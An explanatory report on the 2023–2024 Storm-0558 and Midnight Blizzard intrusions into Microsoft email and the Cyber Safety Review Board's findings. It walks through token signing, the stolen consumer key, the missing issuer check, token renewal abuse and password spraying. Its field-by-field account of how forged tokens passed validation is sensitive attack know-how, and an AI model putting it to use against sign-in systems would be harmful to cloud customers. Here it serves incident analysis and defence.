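# Microsoft's Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard breaches and the Cyber Safety Review Board findings

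## What happened in the two breaches, and how does cloud sign-in work?

Microsoft runs email, file storage and computing for governments and companies around the world. Between May 2023 and January 2024, two foreign espionage groups got into email on its systems. A Chinese group read the mail of Microsoft's customers, and a Russian group read the mail of Microsoft's own executives.

In May and June 2023, a group with ties to the Chinese state, which Microsoft then called Storm-0558, read mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations. Microsoft uses secret signing keys to sign the digital passes that let users into their mailboxes. The group had obtained one of these keys and used it to make its own passes. The fullest account of this first breach is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board,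 a US panel of officials and private experts that reviewed major cyber incidents. The Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) had given a figure of about 25 organisations. The group read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon, as well as accounts at several British organisations. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken travelled to Beijing.

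The second breach began in late November 2023, when hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, started guessing passwords on Microsoft accounts. Microsoft calls this group Midnight Blizzard. The hackers got into an old test account and, from there, into the email of senior leaders and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal teams. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the intrusion a week later. Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had initially been looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself, and that the company had no evidence that they had reached customer environments, source code or AI systems. Microsoft (2024) reported in an update on 8 March that the hackers had used information from the stolen email to reach some source code repositories and internal systems, and that some of the messages contained secrets that customers had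 shared with Microsoft. The hackers also took correspondence between Microsoft and US civilian agencies. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, called this a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the agencies to replace any exposed credentials.

The Board investigated the Storm-0558 intrusion and concluded that it "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and a security culture it judged inadequate. The Board also took note of the Midnight Blizzard intrusion.

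Companies that store AI models in a rented cloud rely on the same kind of sign-in system to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The Board warned that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly move on to its customers' data, and for these companies that data includes the weights.

The Board dated its report 20 March 2024. The Department of Homeland Security released it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

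| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the consumer signing key that Storm-0558 later uses |
| April–August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account |
| 15 May 2023 | First known reading of mail with forged passes; the true start may be earlier, since Microsoft dated it from logs that normally go back 30 days |
| 16 June 2023 | The State Department reports suspicious mailbox access to Microsoft |
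| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| Late November 2023 | Midnight Blizzard starts guessing passwords |
| 12 January 2024 | Microsoft detects Midnight Blizzard |
| 19 January 2024 | Microsoft discloses the second intrusion |
| 8 March 2024 | Microsoft reports access to source code and internal systems |
| 20 March 2024 | Date on the Board's report |
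| 2 April 2024 | The Department of Homeland Security releases the report |

Microsoft believes the 2021 break-in probably led to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence of this. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still could not tell it how or when the key had left the company.

### What happens when a user opens work email

When an official at a government agency opens her work email in a browser, Exchange Online sends the browser to an identity provider instead of checking her password itself. An identity provider is a system that checks who a user is on behalf of many other services. Microsoft's identity provider for organisations is Entra ID, called Azure Active Directory until 2023.

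Entra ID finds the official's account in her agency's tenant. A tenant is one customer's separate area of the cloud service, with its own users, applications and rules. If the agency's rules require multifactor authentication, she needs a second proof besides her password, such as a prompt on her phone.

Once she has passed these checks, Entra ID writes an access token, a short piece of data that records who she is, which service she wants to use and when the token expires. Entra ID then signs the token by feeding its text and a private key into a calculation and attaching the result, called the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a signature fits the text, but nobody can use it to produce a new signature, so Microsoft can safely publish the public key for every mail server to use. If someone alters even one character of the token, the check fails.

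The browser sends the token to Exchange Online, which verifies the signature with the public key and opens the mailbox. From this point on, the mail service relies on the signature. It never receives the password and has no independent way to confirm that the official passed the second check.

Microsoft's tokens were also bearer tokens, which worked for anyone who held them, with no further proof of identity. A thief who copied the official's token from her laptop could use it on his own machine until it expired.

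### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen password

A stolen password gives a thief access to one person's account. Multifactor authentication may still block the thief, and if it doesn't, the identity provider records the sign-in and the agency can change the password. A stolen token is harder to defend against because the user has already passed the sign-in checks, but it also belongs to only one user and eventually expires.

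Someone with the signing key can forge a token in any user's name and present it directly to the mail service, which accepts it because the signature is valid. This bypasses the password check and the second proof of identity, which both happen before Entra ID issues a token, so changing the victim's password doesn't stop the attacker. The identity provider also has no record of the forged token, because it never issued it. According to Microsoft, its analysts eventually detected Storm-0558 by finding credentials in use inside Exchange Online that matched no token in the identity provider's logs.

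Only the provider can end this kind of access, by withdrawing the key. When Microsoft did so in June 2023, it saw Storm-0558 turn almost at once to phishing the same people for their credentials. Phishing is a much weaker method than signing its own authentication tokens, so the switch is fairly good evidence that the group had no second working key. It is weaker evidence about what else the group took, and the Board left open the possibility that the group had obtained other keys and sensitive data.

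A signing key works only for services that trust it. Microsoft ran two identity systems, each with its own signing keys. It had designed the older one more than 20 years earlier for consumers with personal accounts for services such as Outlook.com, and it later built the system now called Entra ID for organisations. The key that Storm-0558 held came from the consumer system, so it should have opened only personal mailboxes. A flaw in how Exchange Online validated tokens removed that limit, and the Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. If so, Storm-0558 chose the 22 organisations from a much larger number that it could have entered.

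### Programs that sign in for themselves

Midnight Blizzard needed no forgery. To follow what it did, one more piece of the sign-in system is necessary.

Programs, as well as people, need access to mail. Suppose the official's agency buys a scheduling tool that has to read staff mailboxes. An administrator registers the tool with the identity provider as an OAuth application, named after the open standard for giving programs this kind of access. The application then has its own credentials, separate from any user's password, and its own permissions, which may cover one mailbox or every mailbox in the tenant. A program signing in on its own can't answer a prompt on a phone, so it has no second check. If an attacker sets up an application from a hijacked account, the application can keep working after the owner has recovered the account.

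In a technical account of 25 January 2024, Microsoft described how the Russian hackers exploited this. They got in with a password spray, trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that repeated failures wouldn't lock any of them. The account they broke into was in a test tenant and had no multifactor authentication. They used it to take over an old OAuth application with access to Microsoft's corporate systems, then used the application to read the executives' mail.

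Attackers still target application credentials. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how another state group, Storm-0940, used AI agents to speed up an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise and then abused application credentials across Microsoft 365, which includes Exchange Online.

### Storm-0558

Microsoft renamed Storm-0558 in August 2024 and now calls it Antique Typhoon. In a July 2023 profile, Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the group is based in China, but high confidence that it is distinct from other Chinese groups. Part of the evidence for its location was that its core activity took place from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time, Monday to Friday. The Board went further and reported that multiple sources tie the group to the Chinese state. It also reported that the group became active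 around 2000.

The group's earlier targets fit an intelligence service's interests. Microsoft listed US and European diplomatic, economic and legislative bodies, people connected to Taiwan and to the Uyghurs, think tanks, media companies and telecommunications firms. The group usually wanted email and got in by phishing or through unpatched servers. Since at least August 2021, it had also shown an interest in OAuth applications and in stealing and reusing tokens. Microsoft had not previously seen it forge tokens with a stolen key.

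After the 2023 intrusion became public, Google told the Board that it could link Storm-0558 to two older cases. One was Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. The other was the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA, whose SecurID devices generated sign-in codes for tens of millions of users. The group behind Aurora had looked for the source code of account login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the keys to their login cookies. If Storm-0558 is the same group, it had been looking for this kind of secret for well over a decade before it got Microsoft's, and the Board counts that history against Microsoft.

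The link is somewhat weaker than the Board suggests. Google's analysts connected "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 with the group responsible for the older attacks, but the Board's findings describe a single actor making repeated attempts. Google blamed the older attacks on government-backed attackers in China, and the security firm Symantec later tied the Aurora attackers to a wider run of intrusions, but RSA considered the proof of Chinese involvement insufficient, according to SecurityWeek's *RSA*. The resemblance in method is easier to trust. During the 2021 break-in, Storm-0558 searched Microsoft's internal documents for material on identity systems and the management of its cloud, much as the Aurora group had looked for login code.

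### Midnight Blizzard

The Russian group's identity is better established, since the US and British governments both attributed it to the SVR in April 2021. Other companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear, and Microsoft previously called it Nobelium. It usually targets governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT service providers, mostly in the United States and Europe.

Accounts differ on how long Midnight Blizzard has been active, probably because they count different activity. Microsoft traces the group's espionage to early 2018. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* dates its rise to prominence to 2013, when samples of its MiniDuke malware began to circulate. ThreatRoundup's *APT29 Stopped Breaking In and Started Asking for Your Login* summarises a profile of the group by the security firm CYFIRMA, which counts 28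 campaigns since 2008. The best known is the SolarWinds operation, in which the hackers tampered with the process that built Orion, SolarWinds's network management program, and reached the company's customers through it.

Midnight Blizzard had long used password spraying, along with stealing tokens and flooding users with sign-in prompts until someone approves one. Its more recent activity focuses more on sign-in and less on breaking into machines. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) reports that a sub-cluster of the group has, since May 2026, compromised the sign-in portals of hotels and similar businesses to steal travellers' credentials and infect their computers. CYFIRMA is more cautious about that connection and rates the group's links to such recent clusters as possible to likely.

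## How did one stolen consumer key open government mailboxes?

Storm-0558 could read government mail with a signing key for personal accounts because Microsoft had made two separate mistakes. The company's systems still accepted the 2016 key, which it had planned to retire in March 2021, and Exchange Online accepted work-account tokens signed with a consumer key. Retiring the key on time would have made it useless to the group. If Exchange Online had checked which identity system the key belonged to, the group could still have read personal mailboxes, but the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that it would not have got into the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other organisation.

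### Why a 2016 key still worked in 2023

Services check token signatures against a list of public keys that Microsoft publishes. To retire a key safely, Microsoft has to start signing with a new one, wait until the old tokens expire, and then remove the old public key from the list. Until Microsoft removes it, a thief with the old private key can keep making tokens that services accept.

Microsoft described the stolen key as "inactive", and its identity system was no longer supposed to sign new tokens with it, but services still accepted tokens signed with it.

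In *Compromised Microsoft Key*, published in July 2023, the cloud security company Wiz identified the key from public records. Wiz compared archived copies of Microsoft's key lists and found a key that had been listed since at least 2016 and that Microsoft replaced between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Its digital fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The key's certificate, a file that confirms a key is genuine and states when it is valid, ran from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, so Storm-0558 was forging tokens more than two years after the key expired.

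The date on the key's certificate probably made no difference because services didn't look at it. The checks that Microsoft sets out for developers include looking for the key on the published list, but not reading the certificate's date. In practice, the key would work until Microsoft took it off the list.

The Board explains why Microsoft hadn't retired the 2016 key. The consumer identity system originally had no automatic way to replace or deactivate keys, so staff did it by hand, and not often. Microsoft later automated the job for its enterprise system and planned to move the consumer system to the same technology, but it hadn't done so by 2023. It put off retiring the 2016 key because hardening the consumer key systems proved unexpectedly difficult. Then, in 2021, Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to the manual process and stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no system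 to alert staff when a key in use was getting old.

Microsoft's fear of another outage was reasonable, because removing a key too early cuts off everyone whose tokens depend on it. Microsoft's *Notification* on a sign-in failure in March 2021 describes such a case. Staff had marked a key to be kept for a migration, but an automated system ignored the mark, and the error disrupted Teams, Exchange, SharePoint and other services. This may well be a different event from the one the Board means, since the Board doesn't name the outage and refers to a manual process. An old key left on the list is harder to notice than an outage, which is obvious within minutes, because the key causes no trouble until someone steals it. Microsoft left that risk in place for two years to avoid another outage.

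The Board argues that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up alerts for ageing keys. This is convincing for rotation but weaker for alerts, since Microsoft already knew that the key was due for retirement in March 2021 and had chosen to wait. Repeated alerts might still have made the delay harder to accept.

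In a July 2023 letter to three federal agencies, Senator Ron Wyden objected to the key's age and also wrote that Microsoft should never have had a single "skeleton key" that could forge access to different customers' private communications.

### Why work email accepted a consumer key

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces how the separation between consumer and enterprise keys failed.

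Some customers wanted to build applications that accepted both work and personal accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft gave them a single shared list with the public keys of both identity systems. An application using a list of only enterprise keys could accept any key on it for a work account, but one using the shared list also had to check which identity system each key belonged to. Microsoft updated its documentation to explain this.

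Developers rarely write such checks from scratch. They use a library, which is a package of ready-made code. Microsoft's libraries verified the signature on a token, but Microsoft did not update them to check which identity system the signing key belonged to. An application that relied on the library alone would accept a valid signature from any key on the shared list.

In 2022, Microsoft's mail team moved Exchange Online to the shared list. The team assumed that the libraries performed every check, so it didn't add the missing one. From then on, Exchange Online would open a work mailbox for a token signed with a consumer key.

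By that time, the 2016 key was at least nine months past its planned retirement. If Microsoft had retired it on schedule, it would have been out of use before the flaw in the mail service existed.

Developers already had a public rule against this mistake. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) requires an application to check that, if a token names an issuer, the signing key belongs to that issuer, and to reject the token if it doesn't. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the document, and Jones worked at Microsoft. Both this standard and Microsoft's own documentation covered the problem before the mail team made its change, but the code that developers used did not enforce the rule.

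Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* (2023) argues that documentation is not enough to change what developers do, and that a library should either perform critical checks by default or warn developers when a check is missing. If Microsoft's own developers misunderstood its documentation, some of its customers probably did too.

Nobody outside the group knows how it found the flaw. Microsoft told the Board that the hackers may have discovered it by trial and error, and that they had been researching its technology and working around its security measures in test tenants. Wiz suggests that they read the library's public source code, saw that the check was missing, and guessed that some services would lack it too.

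### A forged token, check by check

Take again the official whose agency keeps its mail in Exchange Online. A forger with the stolen key wants to open her mailbox through Outlook Web Access, the version of Outlook that runs in a browser. He writes a token with the following contents, much simplified here:

| Field | Contents of the forged token |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Entra ID, for the agency's tenant |
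| Tenant | The agency |
| User | The official |
| Audience (the service the token is for) | Outlook Web Access |
| Signing key | The 2016 consumer key |
| Signature | Calculated with the stolen private key |

The forger can put anything he likes in the first four fields, but he has to use the only signing key he has.

Microsoft tells developers to run several checks before they accept a token. The table applies the main ones to the forgery.

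| Check | Result for the forged token | What happened at Exchange Online |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signing key on the published list? | Passes, but would have failed if Microsoft had retired the key | Passed |
| Does the signature fit the text? | Passes, because the private key is genuine | Passed |
| Is the token meant for this service? | Passes, because the forger named the right service | Microsoft hasn't published whether it checked |
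| Do the issuer and the tenant match? | Passes, because the forger made them match | Any such check would have passed |
| Does the signing key belong to that issuer? | **Fails**, because the key belongs to the consumer system and the issuer is Entra ID | Exchange Online didn't check, and accepted the token |

For the last check, a service compares the token's issuer with the issuer given for the key on the shared list. An enterprise key's listed issuer has a blank for the tenant, which the service fills in from the token before comparing. A consumer key's listed issuer is always the consumer system. In this example, the service would compare "the consumer system" with "Entra ID, for the agency's tenant", find that they differ, and reject the token.

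The forger could try to get around this by naming the consumer system as the issuer. The key would then match, but the tenant would also have to be the consumer system's, which doesn't contain the official's work account. Microsoft tells developers to look up a person's data by tenant and user together. A service that did so would give the forger access to a personal account at most.

Microsoft wrote this guidance for other developers and warns that its own services may work differently, so the example only approximates what happened inside Exchange Online. Microsoft has acknowledged, however, that the check was missing.

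### How the group renewed its access

The forged token got the group into Outlook Web Access. To fetch mail, it used another weakness, in a programming interface called GetAccessTokenForResource, which supplies Outlook Web Access with tokens for Exchange Online. According to Microsoft, the group proceeded as follows:

1. It signed in to Outlook Web Access as the victim with a forged token.
2. It requested a token for Exchange Online from the interface and received a real one, which Microsoft's own system had issued.
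3. It presented that token to the same interface and received a new one.

Microsoft called the last step a design flaw. The interface should have accepted only tokens that came directly from one of the two identity providers, but it also accepted tokens it had issued itself.

Microsoft normally gives access tokens a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. An attacker who can exchange an old token for a new one avoids that limit and doesn't need to forge a token each time. These exchanges also made the cleanup harder, because withdrawing the key would not necessarily cancel real tokens the group had already obtained with it.

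The group automated the rest with scripts in PowerShell and Python. The scripts contained tokens, renewed them, and used them to list folders, find conversations and download emails and attachments. They could send requests through the anonymity network Tor or other proxy servers. By 15 May 2023, the group was also running dedicated servers for reusing tokens, with a web panel that its operators signed in to. The Board adds that the group sometimes used servers close to its targets, probably to make the connections look normal.

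CISA tested part of this account by generating its own tokens in Outlook Web Access and using them to reproduce how the group had extracted mail. It couldn't reproduce the forgery without the key, but forensic work on the group's tools later confirmed that the rest of the reconstruction was accurate. So there is good outside evidence for how the group took the mail, while the public evidence for the forgery comes mainly from Microsoft's own logs, with some support from the key that Wiz found on the public lists.

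### What else the key could have opened

When it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft (2023) said that it had seen the forged tokens only in Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. Wiz concluded that the key could have opened far more. Microsoft publishes separate lists of keys for different types of application, and an application trusts whatever keys are on the list it uses. The stolen key was on the list for personal accounts and on the shared list. Wiz worked out from this which applications would have accepted it:

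| Type of application | Did it trust the stolen key? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only, including OneDrive, Teams and other companies' applications with a "Login with Microsoft" option | Yes |
| Both work and personal accounts | Yes. A forger could pose as a personal user, and also as a work user if the developer had left out the issuer check |
| Work accounts from any organisation | Only if the developer had wrongly set it up to use the shared list |
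| Work accounts from a single organisation | No |
| Any application on version 1.0 of Microsoft's sign-in protocol | No |

Wiz estimated that millions of applications, both Microsoft's and its customers', were potentially vulnerable. Most kept too few logs for their owners to tell whether anyone had used a forged token, and the identity provider has no record of forged tokens. Any application that had stored its own copy of the key list would also keep accepting the stolen key after Microsoft withdrew it, until someone refreshed the copy.

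Microsoft publicly rejected Wiz's report, calling many of its claims "speculative and not evidence-based", according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report on Chinese hacking*. But Microsoft's engineers had helped check the analysis. Shir Tamari, who wrote the report, said they had corrected his work and "eventually they approved everything", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the report "unimpeachable". Microsoft told CyberScoop that Wiz had described "hypothetical attack scenarios" that the company had not seen happen.

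These positions are compatible because Wiz showed what someone could do with the key, while Microsoft described what it had seen Storm-0558 do. The disagreement is over how much Microsoft could see.

None of Microsoft's systems signs tokens for work accounts with a consumer key, so investigators could find the group's requests by searching for that combination. Microsoft said this let them see every request that followed the pattern in both its enterprise and consumer systems. It concluded that the group had only read and copied the email of the people it targeted.

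That search could only cover the period for which Microsoft still had logs, and the group may have held the key since 2021. The flaw in Exchange Online didn't exist before 2022, but personal accounts and other applications may have been vulnerable to forged tokens earlier. Wiz asked whether the group might have found the same missing check in another application first, and whether Microsoft's logs went back far enough to rule that out. The search also left a gap for other companies' applications, because they check tokens on their own systems. Williams doubted that either the developers or Microsoft would have the necessary records.

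The Board accepted Wiz's main point, finding that Storm-0558 could have used the key on other Microsoft and third-party applications "had it chosen to do so". Some of these trusted the key by design because they supported personal accounts, and others by mistake because they failed to check tokens properly. The Board reported Microsoft's confidence that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online and offered no evidence to the contrary. Microsoft believed the group had limited itself, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. The Board thought the group had also put valuable and urgent targets first.

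Microsoft's claim that the group took only email is therefore well supported for its own services in May and June 2023. There is little evidence either way for earlier years or for other companies' applications.

### How Microsoft shut the group out

Microsoft first assumed that the group was stealing real tokens from infected devices, and it did not discover the forgery until 26 June 2023, ten days after the State Department's report. According to Microsoft, Outlook Web Access stopped renewing tokens through the flawed interface that same day. On 27 June, Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in Outlook Web Access, which ended the group's access to work mail. By 29 June, it had replaced the key and revoked every other consumer key that had been valid at the time. On 3 July, it blocked the stolen key for all affected personal accounts, so that tokens the group had already made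 would stop working there.

The Board adds that Microsoft cleared stored sign-in data from other systems to cancel credentials derived from the key. The company also updated its applications to stop accepting consumer keys for enterprise data. This took more work than it should have, because different Microsoft systems used different libraries to check tokens. Microsoft issued the new consumer keys from its enterprise infrastructure, which it considered safer, and improved its monitoring of the identity systems for suspicious activity.

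Customers' applications also needed the missing check, and Microsoft added it to its public libraries on 12 July, according to Wiz. Microsoft told customers there was no immediate risk and they could install the update during their next security maintenance. Wiz told anyone with a stored copy of the key list to refresh it at once. That was the safer advice, because Microsoft could not remove the old key from its customers' computers.

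In September 2023, Wiz noticed that at least one key on Microsoft's current list had also been on it in October 2022, and recommended replacing that key too. Since Microsoft had revoked the old consumer keys, this was probably an enterprise key, and there is no evidence that anyone had stolen it.

The sources give different dates for when the stolen key stopped working. The Board says Microsoft invalidated it on 24 June but discovered the forgery on 26 June, and it is hard to see why the company would have withdrawn the key before it knew about the forged tokens. Microsoft's own dates of 27 to 29 June make more sense, and they fit the archived lists, where Wiz found the key still present on 27 June. The 24 June date may refer to a partial measure or be a mistake.

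Microsoft first saw four new servers for reusing tokens on 28 and 29 June, after it had blocked the key for work mail. The Board reports that the hackers tried and failed to generate new tokens after Microsoft invalidated the key. They may also have been using older tokens on personal accounts, which Microsoft didn't fully block until 3 July. The hackers took the last of the servers offline the next day.

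## How was the signing key stolen?

Microsoft still had not determined how Storm-0558 obtained the key when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report in March 2024, nine months after the company blocked the group's access. Microsoft had one detailed theory, which it had published as a finding and then had to correct.

Later statements suggest that the investigation made little progress. At a June 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody yet knew how the group had got the key. The investigation was still open that September, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, refers to attack vectors "that we suspect the actor used", which suggests that the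 company had still not established how the key was stolen.

### The crash-dump theory

Microsoft keeps its signing systems on an isolated production network. Staff who work there need background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware sign-in devices, and they can't use email or browse the web on it. The corporate network allows both, which makes it easier to break into, so Microsoft's policy was that keys should not leave the production network.

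On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the key had got out anyway:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed tokens for personal accounts crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which engineers use to find out what went wrong.
2. Crash dumps are supposed to leave out secrets, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the exact timing of events, let the key into this one.
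3. Staff believed the dump contained no keys and moved it to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Microsoft's tools for finding stray credentials missed the key there.
4. Storm-0558 then took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment, and probably took the key from the dump.

Jake Williams, the former NSA hacker who had defended Wiz's report, called Microsoft's post "top notch" and said it set a new standard for transparency, according to The Stack (2023). He also said that, to someone who writes exploits, a store of internal crash dumps "sounds like winning the lottery". The Stack noted that Microsoft's explanation was a best guess and that the company had not said when the dump moved or when the group took over the account. Other outlets treated the theory as settled, including ITPro in *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US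 State Department hacks*.

Microsoft admitted in the post that it had no logs of the theft itself. It presented the earlier steps as findings of its investigation, but on 12 March 2024 it had to qualify several of them.

| Step | Evidence for it | Microsoft's position after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The signing system crashed in April 2021 | Microsoft's word; it published no records of the crash | Not withdrawn |
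| The crash dump contained the key | None | Microsoft has not found any crash dump with the key in it |
| Staff moved the dump to the corporate network | No evidence that the key ever moved there | The rules at the time did not forbid such a move, so it could have happened |
| Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account | Microsoft gave the Board dates and described what the group read | Unchanged |
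| The group took the key from the debugging environment | No logs | Still part of Microsoft's leading hypothesis |

The missing dump weakens the theory most, because without it nothing connects the crash with the stolen key. The correction also left Microsoft without an explanation of how the key could have got into a dump. Microsoft now said that the race condition had affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment, and it did not say what else might have let the key past the redaction. Microsoft had cited the scanning tools' failure to detect the key as one of the mistakes that let it escape, but the tools would also have found nothing if the key had never been in the dump.

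Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" was still that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment, and that the group used the engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment. The Board, however, reported that Microsoft had come to see the crash dump as no more probable than other explanations. Both can be true, since "operational errors" could cover many ways for a key to leave, but a hypothesis that broad explains little about what went wrong.

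### The engineer from Affirmed Networks

The 2021 break-in is the best-supported part of the story. It started with Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on 5G and other networking technology. Microsoft announced on 26 March 2020 that it was acquiring Affirmed, and completed the purchase four weeks later. Microsoft told the Board that it believes Storm-0558 had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase, because of the engineer's experience with 5G. If so, the group may not have been targeting Microsoft at the time.

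Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the engineer connected to it from the compromised device. Storm-0558 captured one of the engineer's authentication tokens and replayed it to access the network as the engineer.

From April to August 2021, the group searched SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, for documents on identity systems and cloud management. Microsoft believes the group also gained access to sensitive authentication and identity data.

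Wiz's *Microsoft signing key compromise* links this break-in to the crash-dump theory. The engineer had permission to use a debugging server on the corporate network, which "may have contained" a dump from the signing system. Neither Microsoft's post nor the Board's report explains why an engineer who had come from a 5G company could open crash dumps from the system that signed tokens for personal accounts. This is an odd gap in the theory, though there may be an ordinary reason, such as a shared debugging server with loose permissions.

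Microsoft links the 2021 intrusion to the 2023 mail thefts mainly because it knows of no other time when Storm-0558 was inside its network. The group's interest in identity systems is also consistent with a link, but Microsoft told the Board that it has no direct evidence of one. Reasoning by elimination works only if Microsoft would have noticed any other intrusion, and its record gives little support for that. It did not spot the compromised device before letting it onto the network, and it learned of the 2023 mail thefts from the State Department.

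The timing is also inconclusive. If the group took the key by August 2021, it waited about 21 months before the first known forgery. The flaw that gave access to work mailboxes did not appear until 2022, which explains part of the delay. The 2021 break-in is still the most plausible origin on the public evidence, mainly because even less evidence supports the alternatives.

Microsoft had a process for checking the companies it bought. Depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, it might install monitoring tools to look for signs of compromise, and its internal auditors might examine the company afterwards. By Microsoft's account, roughly a year passed between the purchase of Affirmed and the start of the known break-in, so Microsoft had time to find the compromised device even if the four weeks before closing were too short.

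In recommendation 9, the Board says large enterprises should check acquired companies thoroughly for existing compromises and fix what they find. It warns that smaller companies may have weaker security, and that attackers may target them after a deal becomes public but before it closes. At the June 2024 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was appointing a deputy chief information security officer to work only on integrating acquired companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

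### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft arrived at the crash dump explanation only after a broader investigation. On 27 June 2023, the day after it discovered the forged tokens, it gave the incident its highest urgency rating and assembled people from several security teams, who came up with 46 hypotheses for how a key could have left the company. Some were far-fetched, such as that the group had a quantum computer able to break the encryption and had not needed to steal the key, or that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it.

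Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis. According to the Board, each team had to try to prove three things:

- how the theft had happened
- that it could no longer happen in the same way
- that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today

This design was sensible given that the evidence might be gone. Only the first task required knowing what had happened. A team could close a possible route and add an alarm to it without learning whether Storm-0558 had used it. But this approach protects Microsoft only against routes that somebody thought of.

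Investigators found no sign of a break-in to the identity system or the perimeter of the signing system. An inquiry into insider threats found no evidence of a malicious employee, and Microsoft considers that explanation unlikely. Microsoft obtained the malware that Storm-0558 used to sign its tokens, which helped it search its logs for more of the group's activity. The malware showed how the group used the key, but not where the key came from. After re-examining the 2021 break-in, Microsoft started scanning its whole network for copies of the key. The scan and the work on the 46 hypotheses were still going on when the Board finished its review.

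Microsoft no longer had the logs that could have shown someone taking the key, so a stray copy of the key might be the best evidence left to find. In September 2023, Microsoft blamed its log retention policies for the missing logs. The Board said more broadly that Microsoft lacked the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the theft happened.

In recommendation 5, the Board says cloud providers should log all access to their identity systems and the private keys in them, analyse those logs continuously, and keep enough evidence to detect the theft of a key. They should keep the logs while a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires, and perhaps keep the most valuable records for ten years or more.

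The Stack's question about dates shows why the log retention period matters. The certificate for the stolen key expired on 4 April 2021, and the first known forgery took place on 15 May 2023. If "expires" refers to the certificate, a company following the Board's two-year minimum could have deleted its logs about a month before the first known forgery. The recommendation works for this case only if the two years start when services stop accepting the key, which would have preserved the logs until mid-2025.

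Microsoft reported in April 2025 that its engineering teams were adopting a standard requiring them to keep security logs for at least two years. That is a big improvement on having no logs of the theft, but a two-year rule would have covered only part of the 2021 break-in. When Microsoft discovered the forgery on 26 June 2023, a team that kept only the minimum would have already lost its records from April, May and most of June 2021. Teams can keep logs for longer, and they probably should for signing keys.

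### Why it matters that nobody knows

Customers who know how an attacker got in can ask whether the provider has closed that route and what else the attacker could have reached through it. If the crash-dump theory had been right, Microsoft could have checked the dump for other secrets, worked out who had access to the debugging server, and determined the earliest date the key could have been stolen. Customers would then have had a fair idea of the extent of the damage.

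None of those questions has a firm answer, because Microsoft doesn't know how the key was stolen. The Board considers the loss of a key by unknown means "far more significant" than the loss alone, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness that the thief used. It also remained unclear whether Storm-0558 took other keys or sensitive data. After reviewing Microsoft's public statements, CISA still wanted to know more about what else the stolen key allowed the group to do, and whether attackers could have reached internal servers or further key material.

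By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had reduced this risk by replacing its other consumer signing keys, so any stolen copies of the old ones would no longer work. But the new keys are safe only if the thief can't get them in the same way. Microsoft has since changed how it stores its keys, and says the changes help block the routes it suspects. Outsiders can't tell whether the thief used one of those routes, and Microsoft may not be able to either.

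### Six months without a correction

Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September post that parts of it were wrong. It told the Board so in November 2023 but said it had not decided whether to publish an update. When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information, and that it would reassess the post once the investigation was complete. On 5 March 2024, it told the Board that it intended to publish an update "in the near future". Microsoft published the correction a week later, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

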